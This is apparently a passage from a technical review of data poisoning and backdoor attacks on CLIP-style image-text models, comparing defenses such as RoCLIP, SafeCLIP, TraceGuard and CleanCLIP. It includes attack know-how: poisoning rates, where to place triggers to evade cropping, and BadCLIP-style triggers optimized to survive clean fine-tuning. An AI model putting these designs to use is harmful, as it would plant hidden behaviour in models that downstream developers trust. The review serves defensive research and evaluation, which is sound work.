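The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data. With 300 patched images, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and three million pairs. With 75 patched images, it weakened once the dataset reached two million. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A much bigger dataset may therefore offer less protection than its size suggests, although Carlini and Terzis couldn't test this at CLIP's full scale.

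"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" contrasts its poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0001% with the 1% of training data that clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers typically need. Much of this gap exists because nobody reads millions of web captions before training, so a CLIP attacker can write an openly false caption instead of hiding the attack in the pixels.

### Why mixup and CutMix don't carry over directly

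Mixup averages the class labels of two images, but CLIP trains on captions and has no fixed list of classes. A trainer could still mix two images, treat the captions in the batch as temporary classes, and divide the loss between the two images' captions in the proportions used to mix the images.

This would weaken the influence of a false caption without correcting it. Unlike a Witches' Brew poison, a photograph of a deer with a truck caption has no perturbation to dilute. The text encoder also places captions about trucks close together, so moving the deer image towards one of them moves it towards "a photo of a truck" too. CutMix could remove a patch from a backdoored image, but the remaining pixels would still be partly paired with the false caption.

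Mixup reduced memorization of random wrong labels in ordinary classifiers, so it might also help image-text models. The defenses below use other kinds of augmentation and focus on the link between image and caption.

### RoCLIP gives images new captions

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, introduced RoCLIP, which trains as follows:

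1. Fill a pool with the representations of random captions, equal in number to about 2% of the dataset.
2. Alter every image in the batch with random crops, flips, colour changes, grayscale and blur. Alter the captions by replacing, swapping or deleting words.
3. In every $K$-th epoch, ignore each image's own caption and match the image with the closest caption in the pool,

$$z^T_{nn(j)} = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \|z_j^I - p\|,$$

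then use that caption in the CLIP loss. Add the batch's own captions to the pool and drop the oldest ones.

4. In all other epochs, use the ordinary CLIP loss on the altered pairs.

Early in training, an image of a deer with a truck caption is still closer to captions about deer, or to unrelated ones, than to captions about trucks. Re-pairing therefore interrupts the false association before it becomes strong. With $K=3$, however, the network still trains on the false pairs in 16 of the 24 epochs.

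Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image encoder on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They attacked 16 photographs at once, with 50 false captions for each. The attack succeeded on 15 photographs (93.75%) without a defense and on 2 (12.5%) with RoCLIP. The success rate of a backdoor made with 150 patched images fell from 78% to 0%.

They report zero-shot accuracy on par with ordinary CLIP, but it fell from 10.4% to 9.3% on average over ten datasets, and from 9.6% to 6.6% on ImageNet, a loss of almost a third. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 48.8% to 54.7% on average.

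Re-pairing in every second epoch held the success rate of stronger attacks to 0% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and to 12.5% when 1% was poisoned. It also cut zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 21.3%.

### What augmentation contributes to RoCLIP

Yang and colleagues also tested the caption pool and the augmentation separately. They used 100,000 pairs, with 15 poisoned pairs for the targeted attack and 90 for the backdoor.

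| Training | Targeted attack success | Backdoor success | CIFAR-10 linear probe | CIFAR-100 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% | 37.4% |
| Augmentation only | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% | 48.4% |
| Caption pool only | 0% | 0.67% | 60.1% | 36.5% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% | 39.6% |

Augmentation alone provides most of the protection and all of the gain in accuracy. Adding the pool lowers accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100, but reduces targeted attack success from 12.5% to 0%. That is a difference of one successful attack if there were eight target images, or two if there were 16, and either could easily be due to chance. The effect of augmentation itself is better supported (p = 0.04 by Fisher's exact test with eight targets, 0.001 with 16).

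The pool may matter more against heavier poisoning, but this comparison covers only a light attack. The patch was also always in the top left corner, where random crops remove it easily. If crops keep half the width and half the height of a 224 × 224 image, only 2% of them contain any part of a 16 × 16 patch in the corner, while 74% would contain the whole patch if it were in the middle. An attacker who expects cropping would move the patch. Carlini and Terzis found that random positions even make the backdoor stronger once the attacker poisons more than 0.01% of the data.

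RoCLIP also reduced the success of blended and warped triggers on 100,000 pairs, from 28.0% and 43.4% to under 1%. Cropping can't remove these triggers, which suggests that something else in the method works too. Without a test of augmentation alone against them, it is unclear whether the pool or the other distortions caused the reduction.

Where augmentation enters the training process also seems to matter. CleanCLIP, which was designed to repair models after training, adds a loss that compares altered views within each modality. When Yang and colleagues used this loss during pretraining on poisoned pairs, the backdoor still succeeded 49% of the time. Contrasting altered images with one another can cluster the images that carry the backdoor patch, and the CLIP loss then ties that cluster to the false captions.

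### SafeCLIP separates the pairs first

A simple filter would drop pairs whose image and caption don't match. Yang and colleagues tried this with similarities measured after one epoch of CLIP training, and even set the threshold knowing which pairs were poisoned. When 0.01% of the data was poisoned, removing three quarters of the poisoned pairs also removed 44% of the clean pairs, and when 0.1% was poisoned, it removed 98% of the clean pairs. After one epoch, ordinary CLIP training has already begun to move the poisoned images closer to their false captions.

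The same three researchers therefore designed SafeCLIP, in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), to sort the pairs before normal image-text training begins:

1. For five epochs, train images only against images and captions only against captions. For each item $i$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle \text{NN}(z_i),\,z_i^+\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle \text{NN}(z_i),\,z_k^+\rangle/\tau}},$$

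where $z_i^+$ comes from an augmented view of the item and $\text{NN}(z_i)$ is its nearest neighbour in a random pool.

2. Train on all pairs with the CLIP loss for one epoch, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate.
3. Compute each pair's cosine similarity and fit two bell curves to the results. Put a pair in the safe set if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9, and treat the rest as risky.
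4. Apply the CLIP loss to augmented versions of the safe pairs. For the risky pairs, keep training on images and captions separately.
5. After each epoch, measure the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

In the first step, the deer image moves towards other deer images and its false caption moves towards other captions about trucks, so the image and caption have low similarity when the sorting begins. Using a neighbour instead of the item itself keeps copies of one poisoned image from forming their own group.

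On one million pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data. Poison made up 0.000375% of that set, down from 0.05% of the full data, which is an average of less than one of the 500 poisoned pairs. Without the brief image-text epoch, about 12% of the poisons ended up in the safe set, and with two such epochs, about 7% did.

Yang and colleagues also compared SafeCLIP with RoCLIP on three million pairs. Both attacks in the table used a poison rate of 0.05%. RoCLIP re-paired in every second epoch. Accuracy is the average over the ten test datasets.

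| Training | Targeted attack success | Patch backdoor success | Zero-shot accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.75% | 100% | 17.6% | 56.5% |
| RoCLIP | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 48.2% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | 18.6% | 57.0% |

RoCLIP lost accuracy here, although it gained linear-probe accuracy in its original setting. More frequent re-pairing is probably one cause of the difference. RoCLIP also trained for only 24 epochs, compared with 48 for the other two, because longer training makes it easier to poison. The comparison shows how much accuracy RoCLIP loses at a setting that resists strong attacks, but part of that loss comes from the shorter training.

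On the same dataset, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate to 0.3% for blended backdoors and 0% for warped and clean-label backdoors. It raised total training time by about 30%, compared with about 6% for RoCLIP.

SafeCLIP uses augmentation both in the warm-up and on the safe pairs, but Yang and colleagues removed only other parts of the method, so their experiments don't isolate its effect. Without separate training on the risky pairs, targeted attack success rose from 0% to 12.5% on three datasets. Without the neighbour pool, it rose to between 12.5% and 25%. These rates represent only two to four successes out of 16 target images, so the measurements of the safe set are better evidence that the filter works.

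Augmentation may explain why SafeCLIP matches or exceeds the accuracy of ordinary CLIP. In the RoCLIP experiments, augmentation alone raised linear-probe accuracy by about 11 points on both CIFAR datasets. Ordinary CLIP trained with the same augmentation might be more accurate than SafeCLIP, and the difference between those two models would be a fair measure of the accuracy lost to the filter.

The filter can also handle only a limited amount of poison. With 0.1% of one million pairs poisoned, one of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded. At 0.5%, Yang and colleagues could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones after the warm-up.

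### A second test, with more poison

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, kept RoCLIP's caption pool but changed how their method, OTCCLIP, searches it. A single similarity score for a whole picture can hide a mismatch in one part of it. OTCCLIP therefore compares regions of the image with individual words. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity of region $u$ and word $v$, the cost of matching the image to a caption is

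$$\min_{T} \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv}),$$

plus a smoothing term. The plan $T$ spreads the weight of the regions over the words as cheaply as possible. OTCCLIP gives each image the caption with the lowest cost and then trains matching regions and words to agree.

They tested all three defenses on one million pairs, apparently with 0.5% of them poisoned:

| Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
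|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Patch | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Blend | 99.30% | 23.71% | 5.47% | 0.3% |
| Warp | 97.42% | 26.27% | 3.43% | 0% |

The attack's 56.25% success rate against RoCLIP (nine successes in 16) is far above the 0% that RoCLIP's designers report for the same poison rate, and chance can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained their own method for 32 epochs. If they also trained RoCLIP for 32, the extra eight epochs may have helped the attacker.

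SafeCLIP did better here than its paper's warning about a 0.5% rate would suggest. It and OTCCLIP differ by only one successful targeted attack, and even zero successes in 16 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 21%. OTCCLIP's advantage is clearer against blended and warped triggers. On the smaller MSCOCO dataset, one of 16 targeted attacks against OTCCLIP succeeded.

OTCCLIP also has the highest average accuracy in the paper, at 13.1% zero-shot and 56.7% with a linear probe. The accuracy figures for RoCLIP are identical to the original ones from 2023, when RoCLIP re-paired only every third epoch and faced much less poison, so they don't show its accuracy at the settings in the table. OTCCLIP needs more computation than RoCLIP because it solves a small matching problem for every image and candidate caption.

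### Filtering the dataset

A trainer can also remove suspicious pairs and then use any training method. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned images have unusually sparse surroundings in a CLIP model's representations. One of their detectors gives image $q$ the score

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

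where $\text{NN}_k(q)$ contains its $k$ nearest neighbours and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th neighbour. A score well above 1 means that $q$ is more isolated than the images around it.

Their detectors can clean the three million Conceptual Captions pairs in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. The sparse surroundings appear in models trained on the poisoned data, so the trainer apparently needs to train such a model first. Huang and colleagues also found an accidental backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions that had carried over into a popular public CLIP model, so cleaning can be useful even when nobody has attacked a dataset.

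TraceGuard, which Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *TraceGuard* in September 2026, uses public, already trained encoders instead. One of its six measures finds the images most similar to image $i$ and checks whether their texts resemble its own:

$$S_{x\to y}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \text{NN}_k(i)} \langle e_y(y_i), e_y(y_j)\rangle,$$

where $e_y(y_i)$ represents the text of pair $i$. A deer with a truck caption gets a low score because the texts of similar pictures mention deer. Other measures look for phrases that recur unusually often and test whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better. TraceGuard ranks all pairs by several combinations of these measures and removes those that rank high on many of them. It chooses the amount to remove without knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

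Across 19 attack set-ups, some on models that generate text, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. After this removal, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the set-ups. Li and colleagues also report that some attackers who knew the method escaped detection, and that TraceGuard removed clean data when there was no poison.

Removing 98.4% of poisoned pairs may not be enough to stop targeted attacks. If an attacker adds 200 false captions for one photograph, about three remain, and three gave Carlini and Terzis a 40% success rate. A backdoor attack with 300 patched images would keep about five, far fewer than the 75 that were already becoming too few in their larger datasets. Augmentation during training could weaken the remaining pairs, but these experiments don't measure how much protection it would add after filtering.

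Most work on CLIP also focuses on poisoned images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons the captions instead, so cropping and blurring the images would not affect the poison.

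## Can a poisoned image-text model be cleaned by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on trusted image-caption pairs removes most of the effect of simple backdoors in a CLIP model. It is much less effective if the model's pretraining already compared augmented images with one another, and it barely weakens triggers designed to withstand fine-tuning. The approach matters because many developers download a finished model and can't filter its training data or afford to train a new one.

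### What CleanCLIP adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method in *CleanCLIP*. They trained CLIP models on the three million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions, after adding a trigger to 1,500 of the images. For three of the four triggers, they replaced those images' captions with ones about bananas. For the fourth, the clean-label version, they added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas.

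To clean a model, they fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, about 3% of the original number. They used the CLIP loss plus a within-modality loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\langle z_j^I,\tilde z_j^I\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle z_j^I,\tilde z_k^I\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle z_j^T,\tilde z_j^T\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle z_j^T,\tilde z_k^T\rangle/\tau}}\right).$$

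Here $\tilde z_j^I$ and $\tilde z_j^T$ are augmented versions of image $j$ and its caption. The first term pulls each image towards its own augmented version and away from those of other images, and the second does the same for captions, so neither term compares an image with a caption.

The clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so the CLIP loss alone gives the model little reason to change its response to it. The within-modality loss trains each encoder without the other, which loosens the links between images and captions, including the one between the trigger and "banana". The CLIP loss then maintains the links that occur in the clean pairs, and the trigger's link isn't one of them. Tests with each loss alone fit this explanation:

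| Trigger | Attack success before | CLIP loss only | Within-modality loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) | Zero-shot accuracy before | Accuracy after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.46% | 19.06% | 18.10% |
| Blend | 99.45% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 18.33% | 18.14% |
| Warp | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 18.83% | 18.69% |
| Clean-label patch | 83.58% | 70.12% | 0.9% | 11.08% | 19.33% | 18.99% |

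Fine-tuning with the within-modality loss alone nearly eliminates the backdoors but cuts accuracy to between 11% and 13%. With both losses, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how far a blended trigger moves an image's representation, using the distance $2 - 2\cos\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the angle between the representations of the image with and without the trigger. The average distance was 0.4 in a model trained on clean data and 1.62 in the poisoned model. Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone reduced it only to 1.58, according to their slides, while CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57.

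### How much clean data is enough?

Removing patch triggers takes more clean data than removing the other triggers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs, the patch still worked 53% of the time and the clean-label patch 27.5%, compared with 5.9% for the blended trigger and 0.2% for the warp. Even with 50,000 pairs, the patch worked 50.3% of the time. The blended trigger's success rate fell from 5.9% to 1.7% and then rose to 7.2% as the clean set grew, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The 7.2% is for 100,000 pairs, but the paper's main results give 9.8% for the same number.

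Fine-tuning on clean pairs from a different source also works, but it lowers accuracy more. With 100,000 pairs from either of two other caption datasets, the average attack success rate fell below 10%, and accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1%. That is a loss of about a fifth, although Bansal and colleagues call it minor.

The CleanCLIP paper also tests a more useful model, OpenAI's original CLIP. Fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, planted a patch backdoor in the model. CleanCLIP, this time with 250,000 clean pairs, reduced the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, so about one patched image in six still triggered the backdoor. Accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

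For a developer who only needs a classifier for a fixed list of classes, a better option is to fine-tune the whole image encoder on clean, labeled images. Doing this with 50,000 ImageNet images reduced the success rate of each of the four triggers to 0.17% or less.

### Some pretraining recipes make backdoors harder to remove

How well CleanCLIP works depends on the loss used to pretrain the model. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) compared models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone with models pretrained with both the CLIP loss and the within-modality loss. The paper then applied CleanCLIP with many learning rates and looked for the most accurate model with an attack success rate of 5% or less. The table shows the change in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy before cleaning.

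| Poisoned model | Pretrained with CLIP loss only | Pretrained with both losses |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| ResNet-50, clean-label patch | +10% | −16% |
| Vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | −17% | −33% |

In the second row, cleaning the model pretrained with both losses reduced its accuracy from 23.9% to 13.1%. The vision transformer lost a lot of accuracy with either recipe, so avoiding the within-modality loss doesn't guarantee easy cleaning. The two recipes used different batch sizes (256 pairs for the CLIP loss alone, 128 for both losses), which may explain some of the gap, but the difference has the same direction in all five comparisons.

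These results make CleanCLIP look more effective than it would be in practice, because Verma and colleagues used the attack success rate to choose the best model, and a real defender can't measure that rate without knowing the trigger. This hardly matters for models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone, since longer fine-tuning steadily led to high accuracy and low attack success. For the others, the best model appeared partway through fine-tuning, and continuing could reduce accuracy and strengthen the backdoor again.

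The fine-tuning data must also be almost free of poisoned pairs. With five among the 100,000, models pretrained with the CLIP loss alone kept their accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 30% to 50% of the time. Among models pretrained with both losses, the one trained on six million pairs reached a 5% attack success rate only after its accuracy had dropped by about 80%. For the model trained on three million pairs, the rate never fell below 90%.

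A random sample of 100,000 pairs from the poisoned dataset would contain about 50 poisoned ones. A filter that removed 98.4% of them, TraceGuard's average, would leave about one. Filtering the sample before fine-tuning might therefore make it clean enough, although Verma and colleagues didn't test this combination.

This finding affects the choice of pretraining loss, because several successors to CLIP use a within-modality loss to raise zero-shot accuracy. The loss doesn't reliably keep backdoors out. When Bansal and colleagues added it during pretraining on poisoned pairs, the patch still succeeded 90.7% of the time and the blended trigger 99.2%. A developer who uses it on unchecked web data may therefore gain a little accuracy but lose the easiest way to repair the model later. SafeCLIP also trains images against images, so it would be useful to know whether a backdoor that gets past its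 filter is unusually hard to remove.

### When augmentation teaches the trigger

Image-only contrastive learning trains a model with a within-modality loss alone. It uses no captions or labels, and the model learns to give similar representations to two random augmentations of the same image. Developers can then train a classifier on those representations with a small labeled dataset.

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a self-supervised model by adding a patch to a small part of the unlabeled images. If those images show trucks, one random crop may contain the patch and another the truck, as *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) points out. The loss then pulls the representations of the two crops together, so the model learns to represent the patch like a truck.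 Cropping can protect an ordinary classifier by removing the patch, but here it helps the model associate the patch with trucks.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about the training objective. Training a model to ignore augmentation makes it more robust to small changes at test time, but may also make it vulnerable to backdoors, because the representations of triggered images and images of the attacker's class become entangled.

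Many older triggers fail under contrastive training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that invisible triggers made for ordinary classifiers resemble the changes that augmentation teaches the model to ignore. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* instead optimizes the trigger for contrastive training and reports that its triggers survive augmentation.

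CleanCLIP has the same weakness. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2026) tested clearly structured triggers, such as stripes or text blended over the image. CleanCLIP failed to remove the stripes until they added stripes to its augmentations, and even then it failed on the text, as an earlier version of *Perturb and Recover* reports. CleanCLIP therefore seems to work best on triggers that resemble its own distortions, which could explain why it removes warps, a kind of geometric distortion, so easily.

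It could also explain the results of Verma and colleagues. If a model learned the trigger despite a within-modality loss, using that loss again during cleaning may do little to remove the trigger. Verma and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a third loss, which trains the image encoder to sort images into 1,000 groups. The backdoor remained even when a much stronger model supplied the groups. Adding a new loss is evidently not enough, but the experiment kept the two original losses, so it doesn't show whether replacing them would help.

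### A trigger that survives cleaning

Fine-tuning removes a backdoor most easily when the poisoned pairs conflict with clean ones. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed a trigger that reduces this conflict. They started from a clean CLIP model and optimized a patch so that patched images have representations close to those of real banana photographs and captions about bananas. The model then needs to change only slightly to learn the backdoor. Later fine-tuning on clean banana pictures doesn't contradict what it learned, and may reinforce it.

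They planted the backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then tried to remove it with 100,000 clean pairs. These are the attack success rates:

| Trigger | No defense | CLIP loss only | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| Blend | 97.69% | 57.85% | 18.43% |
| Sinusoid | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| TrojanVQA, a patch from an earlier attack on image-text models | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
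| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |

The result for the ordinary patch almost exactly matches the 17% that Bansal and colleagues found, which independently confirms that CleanCLIP works against simple triggers. Against BadCLIP, however, CleanCLIP does hardly better than fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone. When the clean data came from another caption dataset, the attack still succeeded 87.21% of the time.

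Cleaning also reduced accuracy by about four to five points. CleanCLIP lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by almost as much, from 59.7% to 55.4%, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on a small, different dataset rather than from removing the backdoor.

Both parts of the trigger's design help it persist. Against CleanCLIP, the trigger succeeded 74.5% of the time when Liang and colleagues matched it only to the captions, 65.2% when they matched it only to the photographs, and 87.6% when they matched it to both. Choosing which images to poison raised the success rate to 89.6%.

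BadCLIP assumes an attacker who knows the original model's parameters and controls the poisoned fine-tuning, such as someone who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result. Liang and colleagues argue that the same poisoned pairs would also work as ordinary data poisoning, because training on them needs no special procedure. That is plausible if the victim starts from the same public model. A victim who pretrains from scratch would get a model with different representations, so the trigger might not transfer.

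### Newer defenses and attacks

Filtering out the poisoned pairs doesn't easily solve the problem either. Anti-Backdoor Learning, an older method, flags examples that a model learns unusually fast. Bansal and colleagues found that it detected 65% of the poisoned pairs with a patch and 54% of those with a blended trigger, but only three of the 1,500 clean-label ones. When Liang and colleagues used it to remove 2,000 suspicious pairs and trained on the rest, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

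Several newer methods try to improve on CleanCLIP's fine-tuning. One of them, Singh and colleagues' Perturb and Recover, disturbs the poisoned model's representations and uses the CLIP loss to recover its accuracy. It doesn't rely on a fixed list of distortions, so according to the earlier version of the *Perturb and Recover* paper, it has no bias towards particular triggers, unlike CleanCLIP.

*InverTune* (2025) first tries to identify the attacker's target label, then reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes the model to stop responding to it. It reports reducing the success of leading attacks by 97.87% on average, while accuracy fell by 3.07%. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) tune a prompt for each class instead of the whole model. They argue that fine-tuning the whole model gives little protection against the latest attacks and often reduces accuracy, especially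 when clean data is scarce.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) recommends CleanCLIP as a first line of defense against attackers who haven't adapted to it. The recommendation fits the evidence, although the survey wrongly describes CleanCLIP as a way to filter image-text pairs. According to the survey, CleanerCLIP should work better. It adds carefully altered captions during training to break the link between trigger and label.

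*BadCLIP++* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. It combines a small trigger that resembles a QR code with changes to training that make the backdoor more stable. It argues on theoretical grounds that clean fine-tuning and backdoor training can push the parameters in similar directions, so cleaning doesn't undo the attack. It reports near-perfect attack success against 19 defenses with 0.3% of the data poisoned and no loss of clean accuracy. The result needs independent confirmation, and the attack requires more control over training than an ordinary poisoner has.

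CleanCLIP failed against attackers who planned for clean fine-tuning. The evidence on how its successors would handle attackers who planned for them is weaker. The stripe and text triggers were designed to test CleanCLIP, not Perturb and Recover. InverTune has succeeded against existing attacks, but this doesn't show how it would handle an attacker who makes the trigger hard to reconstruct.
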